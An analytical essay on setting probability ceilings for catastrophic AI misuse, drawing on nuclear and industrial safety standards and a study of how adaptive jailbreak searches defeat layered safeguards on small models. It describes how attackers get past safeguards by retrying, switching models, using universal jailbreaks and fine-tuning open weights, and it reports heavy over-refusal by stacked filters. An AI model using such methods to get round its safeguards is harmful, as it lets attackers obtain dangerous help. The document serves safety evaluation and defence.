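The US government does have standards for preventing people from deliberately setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization, but it states them differently. The main text of the energy department's order gives no probability for deliberate unauthorized use. It calls for a combination of personnel checks, physical security and controls built into the weapon, and for continual reassessment as threats change. Some of the requirements are in a classified attachment. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual*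 (2014) has separate standards for accidents, inadvertent arming or launch, deliberate arming or launch, and security. The standard for deliberate arming or launch is to prevent it unless a competent authority has ordered it, and it also gives no figure.

A likely reason is that engineers can test how a switch behaves in a fire but have no comparable test for how often insiders will turn traitor or how clever those traitors will be. Literal zero remains a research goal here. The Department of Energy wants technology that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon.

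A few people have proposed numerical limits on the acceptable risk of deliberate attack. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Martin Hellman applied the criterion from a 1957 report on accidental nuclear explosions to nuclear terrorism. By that criterion, a risk of up to 0.5% a year would be "acceptable", though Hellman warns that the criterion is open to question. It is questionable, because 0.5% a year comes to about a 22% chance over 50 years. The early military studies made similarly uncomfortable assumptions. One study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and so recommended a limit of one in 125 per year for atomic bombs.

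Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, start instead from the risk to the individual. They write that, by established conventions, a danger begins to look unacceptable when it kills one person in 100,000 each year. For terrorism in the United States, that would mean more than 3,000 deaths annually, about 35 times the actual rate. But this average treats 3,000 deaths every year the same as one attack per century that kills 300,000, and many people would not. Neither nuclear security nor any other field has an agreed limit on acceptable risk from deliberate attack that AI developers could simply adopt.

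### The case against literal zero

The main purpose of Mueller and Stewart's article is to ask whether the extra money the United States spent on domestic security after the attacks of September 2001 was worth it. By their count it came to more than a trillion dollars in ten years. They use a standard formula:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

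Mueller and Stewart assume, generously in their view, that new measures costing an extra $75 billion a year removed 45% of the risk. The spending would be justified only if, without them, the country would have suffered 1,667 successful attacks a year costing $100 million each, a high estimate for an attack like the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010. For attacks like the London bombings of 2005, the number is 33 a year. They conclude that "zero vulnerability is impossible to achieve" and that much of the money would have saved more lives if governments had spent it on things like vaccination or smoke alarms.

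The same calculation gives a different answer for the worst attacks. If a nuclear explosion in central New York would cost $5 trillion, the $75 billion pays for itself if at least one such attack would otherwise succeed every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart respond that anyone who thinks this likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection. That reply is sensible for airport scanners, but it supports strong safeguards on the few AI capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Suppose such safeguards cost society $1 billion a year, including the legitimate work they block, and halve the chance of a $5 trillion attack. They are then worth having if that chance would otherwise be above one in 2,500 a year.

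The formula therefore counts against literal zero but not against a very low ceiling. Its weak point is the probability, which Mueller and Stewart take from history. They have some reason to, since a leading terrorism scholar wrote in 1996 that some groups would "almost certainly" use weapons of mass destruction in the foreseeable future, and 15 years later it had not happened. They argue that anyone who expects a break with the past should explain why. For AI, the proposed explanation is uplift, meaning how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success over what was possible without it. The historical record remains a fair guide if uplift is small, but it is a weaker guide if uplift is large, because past attackers lacked that help.

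Another argument draws on zero-risk bias, the psychological tendency to prefer eliminating a small risk over making a bigger cut in a larger one. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two measures. One would reduce the yearly chance of a chemical attack from 1 in 10,000 to zero, and the other would reduce the chance of an equally deadly biological attack from 50 in 10,000 to 30. The biological measure prevents 20 times as much expected harm, but the developer may be tempted to choose the chemical one so that it can announce it has eliminated a risk. Probability neglect, a term that Mueller and Stewart take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is the separate mistake of concentrating on how terrible an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is. Either mistake could lead a developer to spend heavily on the wrong safeguard.

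Wanting zero is not always a bias. Under the energy department's order, engineers must eliminate a hazard if they practically can. If they can't, they rely on protective design features, with procedures as the last resort. Once a hazard is eliminated, there is no safeguard to maintain, and the hazard cannot return because someone forgot a step. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that never learned a dangerous skill, so preventing misuse of that skill doesn't depend on a filter working every time.

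Even so, the military accepts some risk so that its weapons remain usable. In the late 1950s the Army resisted an extra safety device on missile warheads because the device might stop a warhead from working when someone had ordered its use. The Department of Defense still asks for maximum safety "consistent with operational requirements". Nobody could use a nuclear arsenal that had no risk of unauthorized use, and the same is true of a chatbot with no risk of misuse.

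### Whether prevention is practical

Rescorla objects that, in practice, misuse by sophisticated users cannot be prevented. Safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but developers are in an arms race with attackers that they are unlikely to win soon. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed already circulate widely. For sexual deepfakes, Rescorla recommends harm reduction through the mainstream platforms. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the defences will largely have to be in the physical world, through controls on materials, checks on suspicious orders, and police and intelligence work.

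This is a strong argument against demanding that no harmful output ever gets through. It is much weaker against a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, because the physical defences that Rescorla recommends would help to keep that probability down. If controls on materials are good enough, the probability may stay within the limit even if a model's safeguards sometimes fail.

A novice can download an altered open-weight model without knowing how anyone altered it, and Rescorla expects well-funded attackers to manage without any expertise in AI. This weakens the possible reply that safeguards need only stop novices because experts need less help. Safeguards on the best hosted models would then mainly force attackers to use somewhat weaker models. That is still useful if the weaker models lack the ability attackers need, but only until open-weight models catch up.

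A better reply is that a safeguard can be inadequate even if nobody knows how to build a better one. If a developer can't keep the risk from a new model below the ceiling, the standard implies that it should not release the model in that form. Rescorla notes that capable open-weight models are already available, but a new one may add abilities that they lack. Rescorla also points out that attacks on safeguards keep improving, which is a reason to be stricter before an irreversible release.

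### A ceiling as a standard for safeguards

Zero tolerance can work as a standard for safeguards only if it means a ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe. A developer can apply that ceiling before release, which isn't possible with a demand about outcomes. The ceiling also takes account of stolen weights and controls on materials, which a count of harmful outputs leaves out. Punishment has a place too, but it is a policy towards attackers, and a state can pursue it regardless of how good the safeguards are.

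The ceiling would need a unit, as the 1968 ceiling for nuclear weapons did. A limit per query would be a poor choice because models handle so many queries. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling more than 2 billion a day in 2025, so a limit of one catastrophe per billion queries would permit two a day. A limit per model per year, covering all its users and any stolen copies, is closer to what people fear. It should count only the risk the model adds, because a developer cannot do much about attacks that would have happened anyway.

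Nobody can yet estimate this probability with much confidence, so the rule against single failures may be more useful to AI developers than the accompanying one-in-a-billion figure. Reviewers can check whether one stolen password or one universal jailbreak (a reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards across most harmful requests in a domain) would be enough to allow a catastrophe. If so, the safeguards are inadequate, however low the developer's estimate of the probability.

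## Why one success changes the calculation

A low ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe is expensive to meet. It keeps some useful models off the market and makes others refuse legitimate work. Nobody holds safeguards against sexual deepfakes to such a ceiling, so anyone who demands one for biological weapons needs a reason to treat the two cases differently. The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

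1. One successful catastrophic attack does extreme harm.
2. Nobody can undo that harm.
3. Attempts are few, but there will be some.

The conclusion is that a leakage rate that counts as good against deepfakes can be far too high against catastrophic misuse.

### The arithmetic

Let N be the number of attempts and q the probability that any one of them succeeds. Then:

expected number of successes = N × q

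probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q. If the attempts are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − q)^N, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N.

Suppose people make a million attempts at nudification and 10% get past the safeguards. The safeguards prevent 900,000 abusive images and let through 100,000, which is a large improvement by the harm-reduction standard. Now suppose 20 people try to use a model for mass killing, and each has the same 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The expected number of successes is two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. To hold that chance to 1%, the safeguards could let through only about 0.05% of attempts, a rate 200 times lower. Even a 2% rate, which refusal training and a filter might reach together, would leave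 a 33% chance of at least one success.

The ceiling is strict entirely because of the harm that each success does. The small number of attempts makes it easier to meet. When the probabilities are small, the permitted leakage is roughly the ceiling divided by the number of attempts. A ceiling of 1% would allow leakage of 1% for one attempt, but only about one in 100 million for a million attempts. This is why a ceiling on the chance of even one success would be pointless for deepfakes.

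The example assumes that attempts are independent and that every leak leads to a catastrophe. The second assumption is too pessimistic, because an attacker with a useful answer still has to get materials and carry out the work. If only one leak in 100 led to a catastrophe, the chance of one would be about 2% instead of 88%.

The assumption that attackers succeed or fail independently is also doubtful. Suppose all 20 attackers use the same jailbreak, which has a 10% chance of working. Then either all of them succeed or none do. The expected number of successes is still two, but the chance of at least one falls to 10%. A shared weakness therefore makes a catastrophe less likely than the formula implies, but much worse if it happens.

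Repeated tries, however, raise the chance of a success. A user can rephrase a refused request, so N may be closer to the number of tries than to the number of people. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection (feeding a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards) succeeded about half the time. If their tries were independent, each had only about a 7% chance, so safeguards that stop 93% of tries may stop only about half the people who try ten times.

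Attackers can also switch models. The testing organisation FAR.AI found that safeguards vary greatly between companies, and its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that an attacker refused by one model could try others. If three capable models each had 10% leakage and their weaknesses were unrelated, an attacker who tried all three would have a 27% chance of getting help from at least one. A developer that measures only its own leakage will underestimate how likely a persistent attacker is to get help.

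### How many attempts there are

Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, counted 565 events, including plots and threats, that involved such weapons and non-state groups or individuals from 1990 to 2020. Of these events, 123 involved biological agents, about four a year, and those 123 killed 19 people in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, gave a lower rate of about one bioterrorism incident a year, most with few or no casualties. At those rates, 20 attempts would take five to 20 years.

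Few of these people were trying to kill thousands, however. Four of the 123 biological events, for example, involved sewage. The number of serious attempts at mass killing must be much smaller, though it isn't zero. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. They think such groups have so far lacked the capability, but that wider access to biotechnology could change that.

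The long run of failures is only mildly reassuring. If each of the 123 events had independently had a 2.4% chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. At that rate, 20 further attempts would carry a 38% risk. Ruling out a success rate above 0.05% with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 failures in a row. The true rate has probably been far below 2.4%, since so many of the events were hoaxes or amateur efforts, but that is a judgement about the attackers that the count alone can't confirm. AI could also raise the number of attempts by encouraging people who would otherwise have thought the task beyond them.

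### Worth having, or enough for release

An economist might object that none of this counts against harm reduction. Expected harm is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success. Cutting leakage from 10% to 5% prevents 50,000 images in the deepfake example and one expected attack in the catastrophic example. If an attack kills 100,000 people, preventing it is worth far more than preventing the images. On this view, a leaky safeguard is even more valuable against biological weapons than against deepfakes, so rejecting one for being leaky would be perverse.

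The objection is correct about whether a safeguard is worth having, which depends on comparing a model with the safeguard to the same model without it. But to decide whether the safeguard is enough to justify release, a developer has to compare releasing the model with not releasing it, or with releasing a weaker version. Halving the leakage cuts the chance of at least one attack from 88% to 64%. Developers should install a safeguard that does this, but they should not release a model that still carries a 64% risk.

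Someone who relies only on expected value can also decide whether to release a model, by asking whether its benefits exceed the expected harm. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion a year in benefits, and an attack would cost $5 trillion, the figure Mueller and Stewart used for a nuclear explosion in New York. Release is then worthwhile only if the model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 0.2 percentage points. So expected value also limits the acceptable added risk, but the limit rises with the benefits. A model worth $1 trillion a year could raise the yearly chance of an attack by almost 20 percentage points and still pass.

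Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, rejects that last step. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* describes three kinds of criteria regulators use. A utility-based criterion weighs costs against benefits. An equity-based one limits the risk anyone may impose on others, whatever the benefits. A technology-based one requires only state-of-the-art controls, which is close to how the EU judges safeguards against nudification. HSE objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk, whereas society regards some risks as unacceptable because they are too likely or because their consequences, however improbable, are too extreme.

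HSE's framework combines all three. Above a fixed risk limit, it rules out an activity except in exceptional circumstances. Below the limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Under HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance mentions a suggested upper value of ten times the benefit for risks near the limit. HSE's 2008 figure for preventing one death was about £1.65 million, so a chemical plant near the limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million for each expected death avoided.

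In these terms, the fixed limit determines whether a developer may release a model, and the duty to keep reducing risk below that limit determines which safeguards are worth having. A model that meets the limit would still need any cheap safeguard that lowered the risk further. The best reason for a fixed limit is that the people at risk may get none of the benefit. A biological attack, for example, could kill people who had never used the model. HSE's limit for members of the public is a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, ten times stricter than its limit for workers.

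Limiting the risk that each model adds does not limit the total risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many developers measure risk against a baseline, and they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes models that rivals have already released, each new model can look harmless while the total risk climbs. Ten models that each add half a percentage point bring the total to about 5%. Regulators would have to set a total limit and divide it among the models, as the British regulators of Concorde divided theirs among 100 possible faults.

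### Curves of frequency against deaths

Safety regulators can use an FN-curve (frequency-number curve) to set limits that depend on the size of an accident. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, and the vertical axis shows how often an accident kills at least that many people. A chemical plant's curve slopes downwards because larger accidents are rarer, and regulators can draw a limit line that the curve must stay below.

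HSE sets one point on such a line by treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Studies of the installations came before Parliament, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE says that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit very different risks, such as a dam burst.

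To extend the point to larger accidents, someone has to choose how steeply the line falls. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter from the Dutch university's engineering textbook, gives the general form:

probability per year of n or more deaths ≤ C / n^α

C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. If α is 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer, which the textbook calls risk neutral. If α is 2, it must be 100 times rarer, which is risk averse. Starting from HSE's point, the two choices soon diverge:

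| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit if α = 1 | Yearly limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 or more | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

Regulators disagree about which line to use. The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) reports that European countries were converging on the steeper kind, starting from one in 1,000 a year for accidents with up to one death. At 50 deaths, that line is 500 times stricter than HSE's. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE instead extended its line with α at 1, and it preferred expected deaths as the measure because research had cast doubt on building in an extra aversion to large accidents.

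Very large events do additional harm, which should be counted even if α is 1. An epidemic that overwhelms hospitals also kills people with other illnesses, and it may leave too few healthy workers to keep food and power supplies going. The case for extra aversion is weaker. It rests on the public minding 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 separate deaths on the roads, but each victim loses as much either way, and a regulator that gives large accidents extra weight will sometimes let more people die in small ones.

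The argument for strict safeguards therefore doesn't depend on extra aversion to large death tolls. On the risk-neutral line, the highest tolerable probability of an attack that kills 50,000 people is one in 5 million a year, far below the 1% in the earlier example. HSE designed its limit for accidents at a single industrial site, so the number shouldn't be applied directly to AI. But even a limit 1,000 times looser would be one in 5,000 a year, still well below 1%.

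AI developers mostly don't use such lines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a pair of values, one for likelihood and one for severity. xAI has published numbers for severity but not for likelihood. In the passage quoted by *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company says that it focuses on a "non-trivial" risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The evaluation gave xAI 0% on the criterion of stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

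Actual attacks may follow a much flatter curve than either limit line. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons in which attacks that killed ten times as many people were only about a third as common. If that pattern continues, most expected deaths come from the largest attacks, and preventing those should take priority. But their extrapolation fits the biological record poorly. It assumes one attack a year, each killing at least one person, which implies about four attacks with 50 or more deaths between 1990 and 2020. The biological events that Tin and colleagues counted killed 19 people in total. Rare, large attacks could still account for most deaths, but the curve is too uncertain to estimate their share.

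### Whether tiny probabilities take over

In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner defends applying ordinary expected value to catastrophes. He treats a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century as 2,500 deaths a year. A warning system would easily be worth its cost. Moving people away from the coast would be more effective, but in most places it would cost more than it saved. He argues that the yearly cost of protection has to be compared with the average yearly loss, not with the size of a single disaster.

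In an earlier book, *Catastrophe*, Posner used the method in reverse. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, sets out the calculation for bioterrorism. In Posner's worst case, an attack kills 100 million Americans and costs $1 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention. Dividing the spending by the loss gives two in a million, so if the yearly probability of such an attack is higher than that, the country should probably be doing more. Parson guesses that the probability is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and agrees with the conclusion. But the calculation can't show what to do, and the country should spend nothing if no available measure would reduce the risk.

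Cass Sunstein, who warned of probability neglect, argued in 2007 that people also sometimes make the opposite mistake and underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. He defended precautions against worst cases on that ground. The same calculation should include the burdens and risks that those precautions create.

The economist Martin Weitzman went further in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), showing that cost-benefit analysis can fail when experience is too limited to pin down how bad things could get. The distribution of possible damage then has a "fat tail", in which probability falls slowly as damage grows. The worst outcomes can therefore strongly affect the average, while most cost-benefit analysis assumes they are too unlikely to do so. Under Weitzman's assumptions about how people value losses, the expected loss has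 no upper limit unless the analyst imposes one, and the answer then depends mainly on the value the analyst puts on the survival of civilisation. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

Critics reply that this reasoning would let tiny probabilities dominate every choice. Nordhaus (2010) argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Bailey, in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk*, reports Nordhaus's example that, if the theorem held more widely, the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. Posner valued a life at a hundredth of the usual figure when the chance of death was below one in a million. Parson finds none of the reasons for this discount persuasive.

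Weitzman warned against both ignoring the theorem and being overawed by it, and wanted each danger judged separately. He considered a disaster from genetically modified crops much less likely than one from climate change, partly because natural selection has already tried countless mutations. That is less reassuring about biological weapons, since an attacker may look for traits that natural selection does not favour. According to a research summary from the American Economic Association, governments should consider all potential catastrophes together. A country that would pay a tenth of its income to avoid any one of 15 disasters can't pay that much for each of them.

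The charge has less force against AI misuse safeguards than it seems to. An attack that kills 100,000 people is a bounded loss, and the break-even probability in the earlier example was one in 500, far above one in 100 billion. Shulman and Thornley argue similarly in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without the longtermist argument about future generations. That argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

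A bigger problem is that an analyst can easily change the answer. Parson shows this with a particle collider that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Posner put the collider's benefits at $250 million a year and the chance of disaster at one in 10 million a year, and concluded that it should not run. Replacing that probability with the upper bound from the European laboratory CERN, one in 500 million, cuts the present value of the risk from $500 million to $10 million and reverses the conclusion. Estimates of the risk from an AI model could easily differ by a factor of 50, and the developer who makes them usually wants to release the model. A limit set in advance stops the developer from adjusting the acceptable risk afterwards, though it doesn't improve the estimate.

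### Learning from failures

Controls on deepfakes can improve after they fail. X restricted Grok's image feature within days of a public scandal, and the EU ban requires providers to correct misuse that becomes known. HSE makes this kind of review a separate stage of regulation, when it checks whether its measures worked and whether accepted good practice is outdated.

The value of repairing a safeguard after it fails depends on how much harm comes before the repair. Suppose a loophole in an image editor would let through 100,000 fake nudes in a year. If the developer closes it after the first 5,000, it prevents 95% of the harm. If a loophole instead helps one attacker start an epidemic, closing it afterwards can only help to prevent another one. A developer may therefore reasonably release an image editor with safeguards it expects to repair, but it can't rely on later repairs to make a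 dangerous biology model acceptable.

This difference matters more than irreversibility, because nobody can fully recall a fake nude that has spread through a school either. Most catastrophes would also leave people able to learn from them. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and Tin and colleagues report that 13 years later the federal biodefence budget was nearly 11 times larger. Only human extinction would literally rule out a second try. The problem with smaller catastrophes is that too many people would die before others learned from them.

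Developers can also learn before a catastrophe happens, from test attacks and from users they catch misusing a model, much as nuclear engineers learned from bombs that fell and didn't explode. This weakens the premise, but only for failures that someone notices. People tend to notice a fake nude when its maker shares it, but someone who has obtained dangerous advice may do nothing conspicuous for months. Developers also can't apply what they learn to open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

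### Costly but recoverable cyberattacks

Many cyberattacks fall between the two cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates that a group of extortionists might launch about 120 to 500 attacks a year, each of which can fail at any of several steps. If 10% succeeded, there would be 12 to 50 successes a year, and at least one would be practically certain. Keeping the yearly chance of any success to 1% would require a success rate of about one in 50,000 at the upper estimate, which is an unrealistic standard for safeguards.

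Counting losses makes more sense here. If each success cost $10 million, the yearly total would be between $120 million and $500 million, and a safeguard that halved the success rate would prevent half of that loss. Victims can restore their systems and claim on insurance. Software makers can repair the flaw that the attackers used, so later attempts are less likely to succeed. For this argument, these attacks resemble deepfakes, even though they involve much more money.

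The answer is less obvious for 20 attempts a year at attacks that would each cause $1 billion in damage. At 10% leakage, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, and the chance of at least one success is again 88%. But if the first success led to repairs that stopped the others, the loss would be closer to $1 billion, and money could compensate for most of it. A government might accept that risk for a model with large benefits. It shouldn't leave the decision to the developer, because many of the victims would not be the developer's customers.

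A long shutdown of a power grid should fall under the same standard as a biological attack, because people would die and the lack of power would slow the repairs. So the type of misuse doesn't determine which standard applies. The permitted probability of a success should fall as the harm from one success rises, and fall further where recovery is slow. xAI's threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion treats the two losses as equivalent, although an insurer can repay only the money.

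## What layered safeguards add when attackers adapt

Keeping the chance that any of 20 would-be mass killers succeeds to 1% requires leakage of no more than about 0.05%. A single safeguard is unlikely to be that good, so developers rely on defense in depth. They combine several safeguards, and one may catch what another misses. The layers' leak rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. In that case, three layers that each leak 10% would together leak 0.1%, and four would leak 0.01%. But a determined attacker looks for an attack that gets past all of them.

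### When leakage rates multiply

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example that shows how much the benefit of layering depends on safeguards failing independently. If ten techniques each fail a tenth of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail in the same conditions, the chance is still one in ten, and nine of the techniques add no protection.

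Most real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. For two layers that examine the same input, the formula is:

leakage of both = p1·p2 + ρ√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the leakage rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the layers fail on exactly the same attempts. When both layers leak 10%, the square root is 0.09, and together they leak 1% if ρ is 0, 5.5% if ρ is 0.5, and 10% if ρ is 1.

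At a ρ of 0.5, the second layer stops 90% of all attempts but only 45% of those that got past the first. A developer who tests each layer separately measures only the 90%. In the example of 20 attackers, if each tries once and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one gets past both layers is 18% when ρ is 0 and 68% when it is 0.5.

Two layers can also stop more attacks than multiplying their leak rates predicts. If they never fail on the same attack, nothing gets past both. Adding a layer that fails on different attacks can therefore help more than adding one that fails less often, and Dung and Mai recommend that research priorities reflect this. For example, if the first layer leaks 10% of attacks, adding an independent layer that leaks 20% cuts the total to 2%, while adding one that leaks only 10%, but whose failures correlate with the first layer's at ρ = 0.5, cuts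 it to 5.5%.

### Independent work and shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped for the same kind of multiplication. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If one of three versions has a mistake, the other two outvote it.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran a million tests on 27 versions written by programmers at two universities. Each version was very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Separate teams had made similar mistakes, perhaps because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. According to a University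 of Washington lecture slide, *Probably not*, the benefit of extra versions may be additive but not multiplicative.

Two companies that build filters separately could similarly have the same blind spots, especially if they train them on similar examples. The programs also faced an easier test than safeguards do, because nobody chose the inputs to defeat several versions at once.

Dung and Mai examined whether seven alignment techniques, which are meant to keep an AI system from causing harm of its own accord, share weaknesses. They listed seven conditions that might defeat such techniques, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and judged which techniques were vulnerable to each. The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods shared five of the seven weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to the training process these techniques have in common. The analysis is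 exploratory and does not cover filters against misuse, but safeguards against misuse can share a foundation in the same way.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured shared failures directly in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They added seven safeguards to Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak safety training, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model that classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Two others were probes, simple classifiers that read Vicuna's internal activity. The rest were a filter for unnatural text, a statistical check for odd strings of characters, an instruction encouraging refusal, and a method that runs altered copies of a request and takes a vote.

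The attack was an automated search that adapted to whichever safeguard it faced. It typically tried about 720 prompts per request, so the leakage rates below are those for a persistent attacker.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused quantities. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed when the attacker adapts to each safeguard separately. The second, which the formula describes, is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The third, which a developer most needs to know, is how much gets through the complete stack when the attacker adapts to all of it.

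Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so attacks on different safeguards can succeed on the same requests for that reason alone. To get a baseline for this overlap, they attacked the model three times with no safeguard. The successes in any two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Excluding the guard model, the 15 pairs of safeguards had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Five pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.03, which is well within the noise.

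Alotaibi and Ahmed could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards' failures from that between two attacks on an unprotected model. The safeguards' failures were correlated at 0.5 or 0.6, but the difficulty of the requests accounted for about 71% of that correlation. The measurements therefore do little to help a designer work out which safeguards share a weakness.

In the test on identical prompts, four of the seven safeguards blocked almost nothing. Out of 800 attack prompts, two blocked none, one blocked 7 and one blocked 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Safeguards that never block anything fail on all the same prompts, however different their designs are.

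Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the complete stack's leakage as the share of requests on which every layer had failed when tested alone, then compared this estimate with the measured leakage.

| Layers | Estimate from single-layer tests | Measured leakage | Best layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Text filter and character check | 65% | 72% | 72% |
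| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| One probe and the refusal instruction | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Character check and voting | 59% | 66% | 65% |

So little got through all seven layers that the comparison is uninformative. The estimate was too low in every other row, and none of the four pairs of layers did better than its stronger layer alone.

Multiplying the six layers' leakage rates would have been far more misleading, since it gives about 14% instead of 57%. This is partly because 26% of attacks failed even without a safeguard. Each layer's leakage rate includes those failures, so multiplying the rates counts them six times.

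The guard model's 3% also depended on the attack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed used a different kind of automated attack, the guard model leaked 19%, even though this attack typically tried only 24 prompts per request. The other safeguards leaked less than before, as expected from a much shorter search. A developer who had tested only the original attack would have underestimated the guard model's leakage under the second attack by a factor of about six. The values of p1, p2 and ρ in the formula therefore depend on the attacker as well as the safeguards.

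These results don't show how well the layers around a leading hosted model work together. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only one other model, Llama 2, which is also small and old, and they used single messages, not long conversations. Larger companies can train their filters on attacks they have seen and monitor accounts as well as messages. The method stops working when safeguards are strong, because there are too few failures to correlate. None of 300 attacks got past the full stack on Llama 2, which has better safety training. But even on that model, the six layers without the guard model let through 6% of attacks, compared with an estimate of 1%, so a developer should be wary of calculating a stack's leakage from tests of its parts.

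### What a correlated layer is still worth

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated layers still help, because a second layer lowers leakage whenever it stops anything the first lets through. In the earlier example of a million nudification attempts, a safeguard with 10% leakage let through 100,000 images. Adding a second layer with the same leakage and a ρ of 0.5 would prevent 45,000 of those. The chance that at least one of the 20 would-be mass killers bypasses the safeguards would also fall from 88% to 68%, so the second layer is worth having but not enough for release.

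A developer has to weigh this gain against the legitimate requests that each layer blocks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests on its own and 83 with all seven layers. The 83 included 23 that no layer had blocked when tested alone. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398. Companies tune their filters more carefully than this, because refusing so many harmless requests would drive customers away.

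The most useful extra layer may be one that does a different job from the existing layers. Account bans, for example, limit how many tries an attacker gets. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 7% chance of success per try had about a 50% chance of getting through within ten tries. If the developer bans the account after three failures, that chance falls to about 20%. This works only if the developer notices the failures and the attacker can't easily open another account.

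### Layers that disappear when developers release the weights

Publishing a model's weights removes most of the layered safeguards at once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone running the model can trivially switch off filters supplied with it. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made its hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering. It cannot do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

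The remaining protections are those built into the model by training, such as refusal training, unlearning and the knowledge gaps left by filtering its training data. Fine-tuning can attack all of them, so it is a potential common-cause failure, a single event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. Against someone who can retrain the model, using both refusal training and unlearning may protect little better than using one.

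Somebody also has to do the retraining only once, because others can download the result. Casper (2025), in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had retrained specifically to remove safeguards. Casper also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse material online. It found that people who make such images with AI prefer open models because these run offline.

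### How much retraining the remaining protections resist

Researchers measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a protection survives. Each step adjusts the model's weights based on a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that standard refusal training and unlearning have consistently failed within dozens of steps.

Methods designed to resist tampering do somewhat better. Their developers often report that the methods withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. A step can use many examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

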